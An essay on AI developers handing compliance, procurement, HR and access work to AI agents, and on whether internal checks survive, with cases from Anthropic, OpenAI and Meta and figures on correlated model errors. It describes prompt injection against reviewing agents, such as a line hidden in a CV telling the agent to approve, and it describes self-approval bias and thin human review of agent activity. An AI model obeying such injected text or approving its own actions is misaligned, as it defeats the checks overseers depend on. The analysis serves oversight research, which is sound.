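# Automating compliance, HR and procurement inside AI developers and the loss of internal checks

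## What an internal check is and which ones AI developers rely on

AI developers are the companies that train and deploy the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Like other large companies, they employ lawyers, compliance officers, buyers, accountants, HR staff and IT access administrators. These support staff serve the company without building models, and some of them can also obstruct it. A lawyer can decline to approve a contract, an administrator can refuse a request for access, and an HR officer can hear a complaint and pass it on. AI developers are now giving part of this work to AI agents, which are AI models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks and have some freedom to choose the steps.

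The change matters for safety as well as cost. Developers have set themselves rules about who may use an unreleased model, what testing must come before a release and how closely they guard their systems. Some of those rules may hold only because a person outside the research team has to agree. If an agent replaces that person, the written rule remains, but it is unclear how effective it would be. No published study appears to measure this effect inside an AI developer. The evidence consists of company disclosures, experiments with agents, and research from other industries on fraud, auditing and insider risk (the chance that someone with authorised access causes harm, on purpose or by mistake).

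### Internal control

Auditors take much of their vocabulary from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a private body funded by five associations of accountants, auditors and finance executives. The current version of COSO's *Internal Control—Integrated Framework*, from 2013, defines internal control as a process that a company's board, managers and other staff carry out, "designed to provide reasonable assurance regarding the achievement of objectives" in operations, reporting and compliance. The operations objectives include protecting assets against loss. An AI developer's most important assets include its model weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs to run the model.

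The assurance is reasonable, not absolute. People misjudge and make mistakes, and two or more of them can collude. COSO warns that the whole system may fail if managers can override the controls. It also insists that control consists of what people do and say at every level of a company, not merely of manuals, systems and forms. For example, a security engineer who always asks "what do you need this for?" may be a better control than a form that includes the same question. COSO accepts that a smaller organisation's controls can be less formal and still effective.

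A preventive control, such as requiring a second signature on a payment, stops an error or wrongdoing before it happens. A detective control, such as comparing the ledger with the bank statement at month-end, finds it afterwards. Protecting model weights depends mostly on prevention, because nobody can recall a copied file, whereas a bank can sometimes reverse a bad payment. Testing the model does not help, because controls on a model's behaviour give no protection against theft of its weights, as Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) point out in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*.

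An internal check is a point at which someone other than the person who wants an action can block, detect or report it. An administrator who reads requests for passwords is one example. Internal controls are a broader category that also includes measures involving no such person, like a password rule.

### The three lines

The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), one of COSO's five funders, sorts the people who manage and check risk into three lines. The first line is operating staff, who do the work and own its risks. At an AI developer, they include the research and engineering teams. The second line is specialists in risk, compliance and security, who advise, monitor and challenge the first. The third line is internal audit, which examines how well the other two are doing, answers to the board and makes no management decisions. A new version of this Three Lines Model appeared on July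 8, 2026, according to the IIA's *Statements of Position*. Mims (2026) reports in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* that it keeps this core structure.

In the earlier text, the IIA counted support functions such as HR and administration as first line, while noting that some people put them in the second. By the same logic, a procurement buyer is in the same line as the researcher whose purchase the buyer is holding up, so a company that automates its "first line" to save money may remove checks that its own chart does not show. The IIA also held that second-line roles are never fully independent of management, even if a chief compliance officer reports directly to the board. A comparison between an AI agent and the compliance officer it replaces should therefore not assume that the officer was fully independent.

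Which of these checks AI developers use is only partly public. Gomez and colleagues list the controls that an internal auditor would want to examine. Some concern the model, such as limits on access to unreleased models, protection of the weights, logging and incident response. Others concern decisions, such as release gates (approvals required before a model is released), routes for escalating concerns, and controls on who may override a safety process. Outside evaluators already test what models can do, but Gomez and colleagues see little evidence that anyone gives comparable assurance about the organisational controls or about whether developers comply with their own safety frameworks.

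*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges a significant gap in public information about access to unreleased models. It recommends that developers define who may use their most advanced internal systems and under what conditions, with tiers of access that depend on need and possibly on security clearance. The recommendation is not evidence of what any developer does.

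Corporate filings describe the top of a company in more detail than its middle levels. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration for its planned Nasdaq listing, describes a trust of financially disinterested trustees that will generally have the power to elect and remove a majority of the board. US law also requires managers of listed companies to assess their controls over financial reporting, but that duty does not determine who may copy a model's weights.

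### A contractor by Friday

Suppose that on a Monday a research lead at an AI developer asks for a new contractor to have access to the weights of an unreleased model by Friday. The contractor is good, the deadline is real, and the lead means no harm. The request would plausibly go through procurement, legal review, personnel vetting and the access grant, though companies order these steps differently.

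The buyer in procurement sees the commercial side of the request. The buyer may notice that the supplier was founded three weeks ago, that the lead skipped the second quote, or that the lead described the work as "evaluation support", which would not normally require a copy of the weights. The buyer may also remember that the same lead wanted an urgent exception last month. The contractor cannot start without a purchase order, so the buyer can block the request by declining to issue one.

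Next, a lawyer checks whether the contract binds the contractor to secrecy, specifies where the weights may be stored, and covers any subcontractor it names. The lawyer also compares the request with export rules, promises to customers and the developer's published safety commitments. The lawyer can then refuse the request or approve a narrower arrangement, in which the contractor runs the model on the developer's own machines and never receives a file.

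The vetting officer confirms the contractor's identity and work history and asks about other clients. Current work for a rival would be a concern, and so would a former manager who hesitates on the phone. The officer can withhold clearance. Some answers take more than four days to arrive, so the check may not finish by Friday, and the research lead will see this as a delay whether or not the check finds anything.

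The access administrator acts last, turning approvals into permissions. The request may cover the entire store of weights when the project needs only one model, or it may have no end date. It may also name the research lead as both requester and approver, which violates separation of duties, the principle that no one person should start, approve, carry out and record a sensitive task. The administrator can refuse the request, narrow its scope or set an expiry date. The access logs then serve as a detective control, because someone who reads them on Saturday can see what the contractor copied on Friday night.

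Any of these four people can also report concerns. The buyer who gives in over the purchase order can still tell the head of compliance, internal audit or, in some circumstances, a regulator about the pressure. None of the four needs to know much about machine learning. They are useful because they see something the research lead would rather not dwell on, and because the research lead does not write their instructions or, usually, decide their pay.

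Beyond what each of them can block, detect or report, these checks add only friction, which is the time and effort a rule requires before an action can go ahead, whether or not anyone exercises judgement. If the vetting officer signed every form unread after a three-day queue, the contractor would start three days late and no request would ever fail. Friction has some value, since a delay gives people time to think again and tedious forms deter the half-hearted, but a determined requester can wait it out, so the company would lose very little if an agent cleared that queue in a minute.

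It is hard to tell the two apart from a company's records. A check that produces few refusals may still be working, because people who know that the buyer will want a second quote tend to get one before they ask. A manager who finds only two refusals in a year and concludes that the step just causes delay may remove a check that worked mainly by changing what people did before they made a request.

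### The argument in four premises

The worry about automating these jobs can be put as an argument:

1. Some safety rules at AI developers bind only because staff outside the research team must approve an action, and can refuse it or report it.
2. AI agents are taking over that staff's work.
3. An agent in the role is less independent of the people it checks than the employee was.
4. Nothing else makes up the difference.

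If all four premises hold, automation weakens some safety rules even though their wording stays the same. Each premise is a matter of degree, so the loss could be anything from trivial to serious.

The first is plausible for the contractor but harder to extend to other cases, because some rules bind in other ways. Hardware can make the weights physically difficult to export, the law can punish a breach, and many researchers would follow the rule unprompted. The first also assumes that a refusal stands. If a vice-president can overrule the access administrator with one message, the check was already weak before any agent was introduced.

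Whether the second premise holds depends on what "taking over" means. A lawyer keeps their veto, at least formally, when an agent summarises a contract for them, but loses it when the agent approves the contract. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) applies the 2013 framework to AI systems that generate text, images and code, and covers both kinds of use. Its examples range from condensing a new privacy regulation for a compliance officer to agents that reconcile accounts, assign follow-up tasks and escalate exceptions with minimal human input. One of the paper's five authors works at Meta, but the examples are general and do not describe Meta's practice.

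Independence, in the third premise, is different from competence, so an agent may read a contract better than the lawyer did and still be less independent. The IIA's tests for internal audit are a rough measure of independence: accountability to the board, free access to people and data, and freedom from interference. A second-line employee meets them imperfectly, but has a professional reputation and perhaps a licence to lose, and can resign and explain why. An agent works under instructions that someone at the company wrote and can rewrite. COSO therefore advises companies to separate the power to configure an AI system from the authority to approve or review its output. In one of its examples, an agent posts accounting entries by itself only when its confidence in a match passes a set threshold, and several parties must approve any change to that threshold.

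AI developers face a version of this problem that most companies do not. When a bank buys a compliance agent, a vendor supplies the underlying model, and the bank's traders play no part in training it. At an AI developer, the model that reviews the research lead's request may come from the research lead's own department, and may also have helped write the request. Correlated error then becomes a concern, because two reviewers who tend to miss the same things catch fewer problems than two who do not. This is an inference from how such companies work, rather than a finding from inside one.

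The fourth premise, that no adequate substitute exists, is the easiest to refute because a single counterexample would disprove it. Possible substitutes include complete logs, the remaining human staff, technical barriers and an internal audit function that examines the agents. European rules encourage such substitutes. Gomez and colleagues explain that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to assign responsibility for assurance about how they manage systemic risk, and to report the results to the board or its equivalent.

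### The case for the agents

People do much of this checking badly. A vetting officer with forty open files reads the last less carefully than the first. A buyer who often has lunch with the research lead is slow to call the lead's requests improper, and an administrator who once saw a colleague lose a job over a refusal will hesitate to refuse. Software can apply the same rule to every case without tiring, and nobody can bribe it or pressure it with the threat of dismissal.

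An agent also doesn't have to work from samples. In the contractor's case, it could compare the supplier's address with every other address in the company's records, flag the lead's third urgent exception since spring, and close the account on the day the contract ends, which people forget to do. COSO argues more generally that generative AI can support monitoring and validation that would otherwise be impractical at scale, for instance by comparing the outputs of independent models. The IIA's *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026) describes AI monitoring that tracks which risks a company's controls cover and sends an alert about those that nobody is watching. These accounts describe what the technology could do and have no measured results behind them, but they are hard to dismiss. If they are right, the third premise has the comparison backwards, because the employee never had much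 independence and a well-configured agent would be harder to pressure.

Defenders of the human checks answer that pressure would take another form. Nobody can dismiss an agent, but someone can rewrite its instructions, lower its approval threshold or replace the underlying model, all without having to confront a colleague. COSO warns that crafted prompts can manipulate generative AI, so instead of bribing a reviewer, a contractor might hide a line in a CV that instructs the reviewing agent to approve. Consistency can also be a drawback, since a mistake that one tired lawyer makes once can recur in every contract the agent reads.

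Much of the dispute is therefore about who controls the agent's configuration, and whether the research side is among them. Current agents can notice oddities that no rule mentions, which weakens the older objection that software can only follow rules and would miss the hesitation on the phone. But an agent that spots the three-week-old supplier still has to be able to refuse the research lead, and someone with the standing to back that refusal has to hear about it.

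## How much support work AI developers have given to AI agents

The second premise, that AI agents are taking over the work of staff who can refuse a request, is too coarse to test unless it distinguishes four grades of delegation. An agent *drafts* when it prepares a document or figures that a person then works through. It *triages* when it sorts cases, and so influences which ones a person looks at and how closely. It *recommends* when it proposes an outcome for a case and a person accepts or rejects it. It *decides* when a case goes ahead, or stops, without anyone approving it first. An internal check survives the first three grades, at least formally, because a person still has to act. But triage can easily turn into decision. Under exception-only review, in which people see only the cases an automated system flags, the agent in effect decides every case it doesn't flag.

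Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have all published details of how they use AI agents for support work. Google DeepMind and xAI may have automated more or less of this work than those three companies.

### Drafting

Anthropic (2025) described four workflows that its legal team had built on its own model, Claude, two of which are mainly drafting. One of these two produces privacy impact assessments, which analyze how a product will handle personal data. Claude reads a folder of earlier assessments, follows written instructions on format and the team's usual concerns, and writes a first draft for a lawyer to correct. Mark Pike, an associate general counsel at Anthropic, says in Legal Business' *‘I absolutely rely on Claude’* that an assessment used to take two to three hours and now takes 20 minutes, with a person reviewing the analysis.

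Some of that saving comes from work that can be dropped without loss, such as rebuilding the same format each time. But a lawyer has to find out how the product works to write an assessment, and can skip that step when correcting a finished draft. A draft built on past assessments may also omit a risk that none of them raised. Anthropic reports only the time saved, which would not show either effect.

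In the second drafting workflow, contract redlining, Claude compares successive versions of a contract, highlights the changes and suggests wording from a playbook of the company's preferred terms. Finance staff at Anthropic also review contracts with Claude. Fast Company Middle East reports that when one of them finds a good method, it becomes a packaged workflow that colleagues can reuse.

OpenAI's entire finance department uses ChatGPT Work, an agent that can act across applications and files and stay on a task for hours. *What OpenAI's finance team is becoming in the age of AI* (Estrada, 2026) describes a webinar in which OpenAI staff showed the agent comparing board presentations with actual results. They also said it speeds up the monthly close, when a month's accounts are finalised, though a controller still signs off. Looking for discrepancies in a board presentation is a detective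 control, so the agent does some of the checking as well as the preparation. One presenter said all of it was auditable, but Estrada noted little discussion of how anyone audits the agent's decisions.

Anthropic's *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* (2025) lists mostly drafting tasks for Claude: job descriptions, interview questions, messages to candidates and interview transcripts. Claude also identifies people for recruiters to approach, which is closer to triage because anyone it overlooks may never hear from Anthropic. The company says it does not let Claude make hiring decisions.

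### Triage

Anthropic's marketing staff can paste a draft blog post into a tool in Slack, the workplace messaging service, before a lawyer sees it. Claude compares the draft with the legal team's past guidance, rates each problem as low, medium or high risk, and suggests a fix. It might flag a logo the company may not have the rights to, or a statistic that may be inaccurate. The post then goes to the right lawyer with the problems marked. Anthropic says turnaround fell from two or three days to 24 hours. Pike still reads the post.

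The lawyer therefore still has a veto, and much of the time saved was probably needless delay. But the lawyer may lose a little information, because reading every first draft shows which team habitually overstates its results, and that is harder to learn from drafts Claude has already helped correct.

OpenAI's contract agent comes closer to making decisions. OpenAI (2025) explained that in less than six months its finance team went from reviewing hundreds of contracts a month to more than a thousand, while hiring only one person. The agent reads PDFs, scans and phone photographs, extracts the terms into a table, and flags anything non-standard with a reason and a reference. Finance staff then confirm how the company should classify the revenue, but it is unclear how much they read. OpenAI says that experts review the agent's output, but also that the agent highlights what is unusual and only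 then brings people in, which sounds as if they review only the exceptions.

Both sides have already signed these customer contracts, which lowers the stakes of the review. A finance reviewer can correct the accounts but cannot turn down the deal, so a clause that the agent misses would lead to misstated revenue but would not commit OpenAI to anything new.

The volume of contracts is more worrying. By May 2026, OpenAI (2026) was reporting that a team of the same size handled five times as many. If the team's working hours have not changed, each contract gets on average at most a fifth of the human time it used to. Some of that time used to go on retyping clauses into a spreadsheet, so the time spent on judgement per contract may have fallen by less, or not at all.

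Triage can also let a company check more than its staff could on their own. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* relays a report by the news site The Information on how OpenAI looks for leakers. When an article about the company's internal affairs appears, the security team feeds it to a version of ChatGPT that can search internal documents and employees' Slack messages and email. The system suggests which files or channels contained the information and who had access to them. It is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way.

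### Recommending

Anthropic employees who want to consult for another organisation or join a nonprofit's board must first get the activity cleared for conflicts of interest. They fill in a form with their department, manager and a description of the activity. Claude compares it with the company's policy, asks for more information if necessary, and sends a suggested outcome to an employment lawyer, who approves or rejects it. A lawyer used to get the same details by interviewing the employee.

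This check bears directly on insider risk, because an employee's outside role might be with a rival. The lawyer still makes the decision, but no longer hears the employee hesitate when asked about the client. Anthropic also says that lawyers can focus on unusual cases rather than routine approvals. That is sensible as long as Claude recognises which cases are unusual, but the company does not disclose how often its lawyers reject Claude's suggestions.

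The documented use of AI in managing access to research systems is old and limited. OpenAI's *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI* describes an internal service called AccessManager, which uses GPT-4, the company's leading model of 2023. An employee searches for a resource, and the model suggests a role that grants access to it. The aim is to steer people towards narrow permissions, because employees otherwise tend to rely on broad roles that give them far more access than they need. A person reviews the suggestion at the initial request, and several people must approve it if the policy for that role requires this. The model may well strengthen the check in this design, since it narrows the request before anyone reviews it.

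The grade for procurement is not yet clear. In May 2026 OpenAI and the accounting and consulting firm PwC announced they were building a procurement agent inside OpenAI's finance organisation. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI to Test Agentic AI Finance Tools In-House With PwC's Help* (2026) gives as examples agents that review contracts, which is a checker's work, or make requisition orders (formal requests to buy something), which is the requester's. Both were still plans in May, and neither implies that an agent would approve the spending.

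### Deciding

The clearest candidate for the fourth grade is at Meta, which develops AI models and runs Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. For years its staff assessed new features for risks such as violations of privacy or harm to minors, and a product team could not launch without their approval. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) reported from internal documents that Meta would soon automate up to 90% of these assessments. Under the new process, a product team completes a questionnaire and in most cases receives an "instant decision" that identifies risks and sets requirements. The team then verifies for itself that it has met them. People no longer review projects by default, but they still do if, for example, a project involves new risks or the team asks for feedback. The documents also showed that Meta was considering automating assessments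 in sensitive areas, including AI safety.

Meta disputes part of this. "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta," Rob Sherman, its deputy chief privacy officer, told the IAPP, a professional association for privacy staff, in *Meta's risk assessment updates look toward holistic approach*. Sherman confirmed the questionnaire and the instant decision, but said that the system applies parts of decisions that people wrote in advance, and that a person handles issues the system flags or the written rules do not address.

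Both descriptions can be true, because people at Meta decided in advance how to treat certain kinds of projects, but nobody decides on each project as it arrives. The lack of a decision on each project matters more for an internal check, because the people who wrote the rule never see a team's answers and can't ask about one that looks odd.

Much of the power that the reviewers lost went to the product team rather than to software. The team describes its own project and confirms its own compliance, so the people who want the launch now do part of the review. Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at Meta, told Allyn and Bond that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and have no incentive to prioritize privacy. Meta replied that it audits the automated decisions on projects that people have not assessed. This replaces a control that prevents problems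 with one that detects them afterwards, which is reasonable only if the company can withdraw a feature before it does much damage.

Meta later described a less drastic arrangement. In *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*, Michel Protti (2026), who runs compliance and privacy for Meta's products, says that in most cases AI makes a first pass while experts double-check for accuracy and concentrate on new or high-impact problems. He also wants manual processes to be "the fallback". He does not specify whether the experts check every case or a sample, which makes a large difference because Meta carries out tens of thousands of risk and compliance reviews a year.

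These reviews mostly concern consumer products. They show that an AI developer will automate a step where staff could refuse approval when volume is high and delay is expensive, but not that any developer has automated decisions about releasing a new model or granting access to its weights.

### Smaller teams and dismissed staff

Automation can shrink a support team's share of a company without layoffs, if the company grows and the team does not. Of these three companies, only Meta dismissed people. In October 2025 it let go of more than 100 employees in its risk organisation, most of whom reviewed projects for privacy and integrity risks, according to The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025), which cites The New York Times. In a memo to staff quoted in Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*, Protti credited a more automated process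 and concluded that "we don't need as many roles in some areas as we once did."

Besides automation, a Meta spokesperson cited the maturity of the programme and a wish to innovate faster, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Automation for Privacy Compliance Brings Set of Risks* (2025). Meta declined to tell the outlet how many people it had laid off or how many still worked on privacy compliance. The team belonged to an organisation that had rebuilt Meta's privacy programme, partly to uphold a $5 billion settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. Meta cut the reviewers' jobs despite this legal obligation, and it remains answerable for the outcome.

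The evidence from Anthropic points to slower hiring. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that the company was processing more contracts as agents spread. A Chinese summary of the study, 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, adds that Anthropic tripled in size within a year while agent assistants, automated review and outsourced ticket handling kept the clerical staff small. Because ticket handling was outsourced, some of the apparently missing employees work for another firm. The study also found that the junior share of technical hires fell from 27% to 9%, but that figure does not cover lawyers or procurement staff. Anthropic's legal team is growing, and the company has advertised for a *Legal Program Manager, Contracts and Governance* to help build controls for its sales contracts.

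OpenAI's finance team is also small for the scale of the business. Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, says it has about 200 people and calls it lean. Agents may be part of the reason, but OpenAI is also a young company that has grown very fast, so hiring may have lagged behind revenue. The figure is not evidence that OpenAI dismissed anyone.

Elsewhere, slower hiring appears to be more common than layoffs. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, found few layoffs but reduced hiring. This difference matters less for internal checks than for the workers affected. If the number of contracts grows fivefold and the number of reviewers stays the same, each contract gets less human review, even if no one was laid off.

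### Promotion and independent evidence

Most of this evidence comes from companies that sell the product they describe. Pike, who gives the fullest account of Anthropic's legal workflows, is also the product lead for Claude for the legal industry (Artificial Lawyer, *AL Interview*). OpenAI's description of its contract agent is part of a series that its chief commercial officer launched because customers kept asking how the company uses its own technology (Lionetti, 2025, *Building OpenAI with OpenAI*).

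Sellers of AI agents have an obvious reason to exaggerate the time saved, but they may also exaggerate human control, since a customer's lawyers will want to hear that a person approves everything. On a marketing page that lists 16 finance workflows, OpenAI reserves for staff the decisions "only people can own", but that phrase doesn't specify which decisions those are. Exaggerating human control would distort measurements of delegation more than exaggerating time saved, because it would make agents seem to be only giving recommendations when they are making decisions.

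The study by Wilmers and colleagues is better evidence on this point, even though they work for Anthropic. They found that a non-technical employee would need half the working week just to read everything their Claude agents produce. Employees have other work to do, so some of that output presumably goes unread. The finding covers all output, including rough work that nobody needs to read, so it does not show that staff approve conflict-of-interest forms without reading them. But it casts doubt on any claim that a person reviews everything agents do, and a company interested only in selling its product would have little reason to publish it.

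The study also found that by August 2026 the hours of agents working interactively with employees outnumbered employees' own hours by six to one. This ratio does not show what share of the company's work agents do. Many of them write and test software, and *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) notes that they spend more time waiting for human input than getting work done. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that this waiting accounts for 80% of session delays. Outside researchers have also questioned the study's framing and the motives behind it ahead of Anthropic's expected stock-market listing, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring; Experts Question the Report* (2026), which relays an article in The Guardian.

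Allyn and Bond's account is the only one here that rests on leaked documents, and the only one that describes an automated system making decisions. Three companies are too few to prove that voluntary disclosures omit the highest grade of delegation, and Meta conducts an unusual number of product reviews. The second premise is well supported for preparing decisions, but for making them it has clear support only at Meta.

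Several functions from the contractor example are missing from these accounts. None describes an agent that vets a contractor, clears a transfer under export rules or gives final permission to copy model weights. None describes an agent that hears employees' complaints either, which is among the most sensitive parts of an HR officer's job. Companies write customer stories about work they are proud to have sped up, so these omissions don't show whether people still do all of this.

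## Separation of duties when AI agents request, approve and pay

OpenAI and PwC are planning a procurement agent that might review contracts, request purchases, or both. Finance departments normally give those duties to different people so that neither "can complete a harmful action alone", in the words of *L3M* (2026), a paper on software for running AI agents.

Splitting a task deters fraud because a thief then needs an accomplice. An employee who can order but not pay has to propose the theft to a colleague, who may refuse, report it, or agree and later confess. The split also catches honest mistakes, since the colleague sees the purchase afresh and may notice that someone typed 1,000 instead of 100. Deterrence depends on the colleague's willingness to refuse, while catching mistakes depends on the colleague not making the same ones, so an AI agent could be good at one and poor at the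 other.

### From new supplier to payment

Suppose an AI developer buys $40,000 of network switches. Companies organise this differently, but a typical purchase has five steps, with different people responsible for them:

1. *Vendor set-up.* A clerk adds the supplier to the approved list after confirming that it exists and that the bank account belongs to it.
2. *Purchase order.* An engineer asks for the switches, a manager with a budget approves, and a buyer sends the supplier an order stating quantity and price.
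3. *Receipt.* Whoever unloads the delivery counts the boxes and records the number.
4. *Invoice matching.* An accounts clerk compares the supplier's invoice with the order and the receipt.
5. *Payment.* Someone else releases the money, and another colleague later compares the bank statement with the ledger.

An employee who controls both vendor set-up and payment can invent a supplier and pay it. One who controls both ordering and receipt can sign for equipment that never arrived and split the payment with the seller.

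Invoice matching is a strong control because the order comes from the buyer, the receipt from the loading dock and the invoice from the supplier. A fake invoice fails unless someone also fakes a receipt. The comparison is simple arithmetic, which ordinary accounting software has done for decades. Language models are useful for untidy cases, such as a photographed invoice or a price that differs from the order because of freight charges.

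Small purchases usually get less scrutiny. *Separation of Skilling Context for Standard Operating Procedure-based Agents* (2026) includes a sample purchasing procedure that companies could give to agents. The employee confirms that the expense is under $250, asks the manager of the purchasing department for approval, and moves on to the purchase order. People can evade such limits by splitting a purchase, for example turning one of $900 into four of $225. A manager who sees the requests days apart may miss this, but software that reads them all together should catch it.

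Technical limits can also make an agent's authority narrower than an employee's usually is. In one example from *Provable Compliance* (2026), a fictional company lets its procurement agent pay for approved cloud services up to $5,000 at a time and $25,000 a month. In another, the system releases a payment file only if two approvers approved exactly the same file, so nobody can change an account number between the first approval and the second. This is stricter than many paper processes, but it proves only that two authorised parties agreed, which is a weaker check if both would overlook the same thing.

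### One trader, both offices

The British merchant bank Barings collapsed in February 1995 after Nick Leeson, a trader in Singapore, lost £827 million. Leeson ran both the bank's futures trading in Singapore and the settlement office there, where staff confirm trades, record them and arrange payment. Settlement clerks normally act as a check on traders by comparing their records of the day's trades with the exchange's, but the clerks in Singapore reported to Leeson.

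From 1992 Leeson hid losses in error account 88888, which he kept out of the reports to London. When the exchange demanded more cash to cover the losing positions, he asked London for it, and head office sent the money without matching it to clients' trades. An internal audit warned in 1994 that Leeson controlled both the front and back offices and recommended separating them, but managers had not done so by the time Barings collapsed and the Dutch bank ING bought it for £1.

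Leeson made the trades and other people recorded them, so a chart showing only who performed each task might have looked acceptable. The separation failed because the people recording the trades took instructions from him. Two AI agents with different job titles would have the same problem if one research lead could edit the instructions of both.

### Whether two agents on one model are two parties

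AI developers already rely on agents to review other agents' research work. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), from the safety organisation Apollo Research, estimates from company disclosures that people review less than 0.01% of internal agent activity. It also finds that people still give the most consequential approvals, such as for deploying a model. If developers also come to rely on agents to review purchases, the agent requesting a purchase and the agent approving it may well run on the same model.

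The agents would still be two parties in some respects. An agent without payment credentials cannot pay anyone, whatever model it runs on. Giving the approver its own conversation also helps. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to judge the risk or correctness of the same action, such as a change to a program, either in a fresh conversation or in one where the action already appeared as their own work. The models were often more lenient in the second case. In one test they were five times more likely to approve code that followed a prompt injection, which is a malicious instruction hidden in material that a model reads. Telling a model that it had written the code made little difference.

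An agent that approves its own request in the same conversation is therefore a worse check than a second copy of the model that sees the request without that conversation. The experiments covered code and computer use, not invoices, but purchasing probably has the same problem.

A dishonest employee has to find a colleague who is willing to steal and won't back out, but a dishonest supplier dealing with two copies of one model may only need one message, because a message that works on one copy may well work on the other. This is an inference from how such systems work, and a company could weaken the attack by not showing the approving agent anything the supplier wrote.

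The risk of shared mistakes is easier to quantify. Let *p* be the chance that each reviewer misses a fault, and let ρ (the Greek letter rho) be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if the two always miss the same faults. Then

P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

The first term is the chance that two unrelated reviewers both miss, and the second is the extra risk from overlap. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) derives a more general version for reviewers with different miss rates. It follows from the definition of correlation and needs no assumption about how the reviewers work.

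If each reviewer misses 10% of faults and their misses are independent, 1% of faults get past both. If the correlation between their misses (ρ) is 0.5, the figure is 1% + 0.5 × 9%, or 5.5%. Out of 10,000 faulty invoices, 550 would get through instead of 100. The second reviewer would miss 55% of the faults that the first missed, compared with 10% of all faults.

When reviewers' errors are correlated, assuming independence distorts a company's estimates more as the reviewers improve. If two reviewers each miss 1% of faults, independence implies that both miss one fault in 10,000, but with ρ at 0.5 both miss about 50. A company that assumed independence would therefore underestimate its losses about fiftyfold, although this pair is still far safer than the pair that missed 10% each.

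### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of the question, covered more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing among the wrong answers. When wrong, models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

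The researchers also had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions, and the models' differences from human ratings were strongly correlated too. Some of that correlation may come from the human ratings, since an odd rating by a person makes every model look wrong in the same direction.

Legal questions produce the same pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model answered correctly 98.4% of the time.

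How often two models choose the same wrong option is a different measure from ρ. An approver has only two options, so two approvers who are both wrong must agree, and the relevant measure is how often they are wrong together. Two studies from 2026 measured this directly. In one, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families were given 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The answer chosen by most of 100 human annotators counted as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine votes carried about as much information as two independent ones. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent.

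*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested newer models on a different task, choosing the better of two responses to a prompt. Ten judges, made from five small open-weight models with two styles of prompt each, had an average error correlation of 0.21. The average was 0.56 for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies. Those three were right 91–93% of the time, but they made errors together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Adjusting for how hard each item was for the weaker models barely changed the correlation among the stronger ones on that test.

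The table applies the measured correlations to two reviewers who each miss 10% of faults.

| Reviewers | Error correlation | Both miss |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 1.0% |
| Ten open-weight judges (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 2.9% |
| One model trained twice from different random seeds (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.36–0.39 | 4.2–4.5% |
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 4.5% |
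| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 6.0% |
| Reviewers that always miss the same faults | 1 | 10.0% |

None of these studies tested invoices, so the last column is an illustration, not a forecast. Two agents running on the same model would probably overlap more than the two separately trained versions in the table, though different instructions and documents might reduce this. Some published correlations are also less alarming than they look. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. But an unexpected event surprises every forecaster, so even people who had never met would make correlated errors on such questions.

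People also share mistakes. On Kohli's three sets of sentences, the models were worth between 2.2 and 2.5 independent votes, and the human annotators between 4.0 and 5.8. The annotators were clearly more independent, but well short of fully so. The comparison also favors them because their majority view defined the right answer, so a misreading shared by most of them counted as correct.

Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open-weight models judge whether claims were true. When two models accepted the same false claim, correlation between models accounted for about half of the cases and ordinary inaccuracy for the rest. Pairing models from different families, an obvious remedy, lowered the correlation but barely reduced the number of shared errors.

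The formula also assumes that both reviewers look for the same fault, but in a well-designed purchasing process they check different things. An agent that counts boxes from a warehouse camera and an agent that reads the supplier's invoice could catch each other's mistakes even if they ran on the same model, because their information comes from separate sources. They would lose this protection if both read only the supplier's PDF.

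### What suppliers and customers talked agents into

The best-documented case of one agent approving another's financial decisions took place at an AI developer, in a small shop that sold snacks. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, put an agent named Claudius in charge of the shop, which was in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claudius, which ran on Claude, chose stock, found suppliers and set prices, while employees dealt with it over Slack and tried to outwit it.

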